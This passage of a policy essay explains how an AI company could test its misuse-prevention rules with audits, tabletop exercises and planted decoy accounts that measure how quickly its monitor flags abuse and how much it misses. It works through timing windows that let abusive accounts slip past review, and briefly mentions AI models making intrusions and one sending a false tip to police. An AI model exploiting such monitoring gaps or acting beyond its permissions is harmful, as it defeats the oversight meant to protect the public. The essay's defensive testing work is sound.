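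Random inspections also fail if people can recognise the inspector. In Munich, ticket inspections were about as frequent as they should be under a similar model, yet in 1997 the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suspects that regular fare dodgers spotted the inspectors in time. Alder's audits would have the same weakness if, for example, they always came from the same network address.

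### Rehearsing the response

A tabletop exercise tests whether people can do what the timeline assumes. At Alder, the organiser announces that the monitor has flagged 20 accounts at 6 pm on a Friday. The staff discover that the next reviewer starts work at 9 am on Monday, 63 hours later. Adding 2 hours for detection and 1 for suspension gives the group 66 hours, enough for four searches. An engineer on call all weekend could suspend the accounts in minutes, but the policy forbids it.

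Alder could let the engineer suspend accounts without waiting for a review whenever the queue contains five or more that seem connected. The group would then have to keep to four accounts, which can make 5,500 requests in 66 hours, just short of one search. If the rule required six connected accounts, the group could use five and complete a search. The rule still depends on the monitor detecting that accounts are connected.

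Exercises are more useful if the organisers take away something the participants rely on. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions about FlowGPT, an imaginary government-backed model that criminals use for cyberattacks. In the second round, the organisers added a rival open-weight model with equal abilities and few safeguards, so participants could no longer solve the problem by putting pressure on one company. Adding a similar rival to an exercise would show Alder that its usage limits matter only while criminals have no good alternative.

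### Planting harmless incidents

Until Alder measures its detection time, the 2 hours in its calculation are a guess. To measure it, Alder could have a few employees open 20 ordinary-looking accounts and imitate the criminal group's behaviour against mock hospital software. The people who run the monitor would know that such tests happen, but not when or from which accounts.

Researchers have used this method on public services. In *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India*, Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) sent decoy visitors to police stations, posing as citizens. In Chile, mystery shoppers tried to buy hake during the ban. Inspections of all kinds had cut visible sales of fresh hake by about 18 percentage points. When the shoppers' count included hidden and frozen fish, the fall was only 13 points and could have been due to chance. A regulator that relied on what its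 inspectors saw would have overestimated the effect of the inspections.

Suppose the monitor flags 16 of Alder's 20 accounts, typically after 5 hours, and misses the other four. The slower detection does little damage, because four accounts still can't finish a search over a weekend. The missed accounts are a bigger problem, because nothing would stop them from finishing a search every three days. No rule created this gap, so it is a failure of the monitor rather than an exploitable window, but Alder would have been unlikely to find it by only reading the policy.

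Twenty accounts are too few to measure the miss rate precisely. With four misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 percent. Even if the monitor caught all 20, it might still miss 14 percent of such accounts, since a monitor that bad would get a perfect score about one time in 20. Planted violations can also show how often audits fail. If an audit finds only 80 percent of violations, the chance of an audit in the earlier example has to rise from 10 to 12.5 percent to compensate.

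Planted incidents shouldn't reach outsiders. Claude's false tip, for example, reached the Philadelphia police site. Staff should also treat every alert as real until someone who knows about the test says otherwise. Responders at OpenAI let a hacking test continue after an alarm, in a setting where alarms were normal.

### Deciding when to revise the rule

Rules tend to outlive the conditions they were written for, and Ireland kept its broadcast moratorium for more than 30 years before a leak prompted the review that ended it. Alder can write its reasons for a review into the policy:

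- detection takes more than 8 hours in any planted incident, because four accounts could then finish a search over a weekend;
- the average review takes more than 24 hours for a week, because waits grow very quickly once a queue is nearly full;
- someone releases an open-weight model as capable as Alder's;
- anybody uses one of the known windows;
- a year passes without a review.

Numerical conditions for reassessing the policy are harder to ignore than a promise to keep it under review. But people can deliberately stay below the thresholds, so Alder should remain free to act sooner. The idea is already familiar to AI developers, as a safety framework published by METR (2025) has a section on what should trigger a reassessment.

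### Does publishing the results help attackers?

A company that publishes its largest window tells criminals where to look. Security specialists have argued for more than a century about whether to rely on secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, concede that hiding a system's design can make an attack harder. They object to relying on secrecy because designers then feel safer than they are and outsiders can't point out mistakes.

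Kerckhoffs allowed one secret, the key, which its owners can easily replace. Alder's equivalents are the audit dates and the names of the test accounts. Alder can safely announce that each business customer has a 10 percent chance of an audit every day. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) explains that an inspector can gain by announcing a strategy and committing to it, because the announcement itself deters people. Customers will learn the length of the review queue from experience, so hiding it protects very little.

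The monitor's miss rate is different because outsiders can't easily measure it and Alder can't fix it quickly. It makes sense for Alder to give the full results to a regulator immediately and publish them after a repair. Security researchers already accept a similar delay in coordinated disclosure, as Hall and colleagues describe. Alder should set the publication date in advance, or it could put off both the repair and publication indefinitely.

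### Is random enforcement fair?

Random audits feel arbitrary when two customers behave identically and only one has to spend an afternoon answering an auditor's questions, even if both had the same chance of being audited. The complaint is stronger when the chances differ. The Los Angeles program worked better than one with equal chances because it favoured some targets, but a company that audits small or foreign customers more often needs evidence that they pose a greater risk.

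Alder can reduce the burden by auditing records without interrupting the service. A computer should make the random draws, because people who try to be random fall into patterns, as the airport's police did. Alder can also let an outsider confirm that the draws were random.

A heavy penalty lets a company do fewer audits, but it also makes a mistaken finding more damaging. If Alder halves the penalty in the example from 9 to 4.5, it has to raise the chance of an audit from 10 to about 18 percent. The extra audits would be worthwhile to protect customers who have done nothing wrong, especially if audits are cheap.

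### What exercises miss

People design exercises around attacks they can imagine. Probably no one at OpenAI would have written a scenario like the Hugging Face intrusion. The fish sellers in Chile also found hiding places that inspectors hadn't thought to check.

Alder can hire outsiders for the separate team and pay them more for a plan that nobody at the company had foreseen. It can also try the new rules on a small share of accounts for a month and watch what people do. But criminals may behave well during a trial if they expect a bigger opportunity later, for the reasons Axelrod and Iliev give. Planted incidents and conditions for revision help more, because they can reveal a failing defence even if nobody has imagined the attack. An exercise can therefore give strong evidence that a policy has a window, but only weak evidence that it has none.

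### Who has published such tests?

No AI company is known to have published a full test of this kind on one of its own policies. Anthropic came close to doing one step of it in its published experiment on dangerous permission prompts in Claude Code. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported how long they took to notice their models' intrusions, but those figures come from real incidents, after the damage was done.

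OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, that it has formal incident response plans with thresholds for escalation and staff on call. The institute found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. In a survey the same year, the institute asked companies whether they had run a live emergency drill in the past 12 months and whether they had tested a return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Those are good questions because, unlike a plan, a drill produces a response time. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that the industry was preparing for worst cases, but those preparations are also plans rather than published tests.

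Outside assessments mostly examine what companies have written down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Such scoring can reveal a missing commitment, but not how long a company takes to act on the commitments it has made. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) advised Meta to set measurable thresholds in its framework and arrange audits of it. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the companies' industry body, wrote in May that the field was still in the early stages of developing ways to report and respond to incidents.

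Public bodies have run exercises but published little about the results. In June 2024 CISA held its first exercise with companies on an AI security incident. The four-hour exercise simulated an attack involving an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. CISA did not disclose what the incident was, and Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes this as standard practice. RAND published more about its European sessions, including the six issues that dominated discussion. These included how to decide when AI-enabled attacks amount to a national crisis and how a government could act against a company it had publicly backed and funded. The RAND sessions tested how officials would handle an invented crisis, but not whether an existing AI policy had a window.
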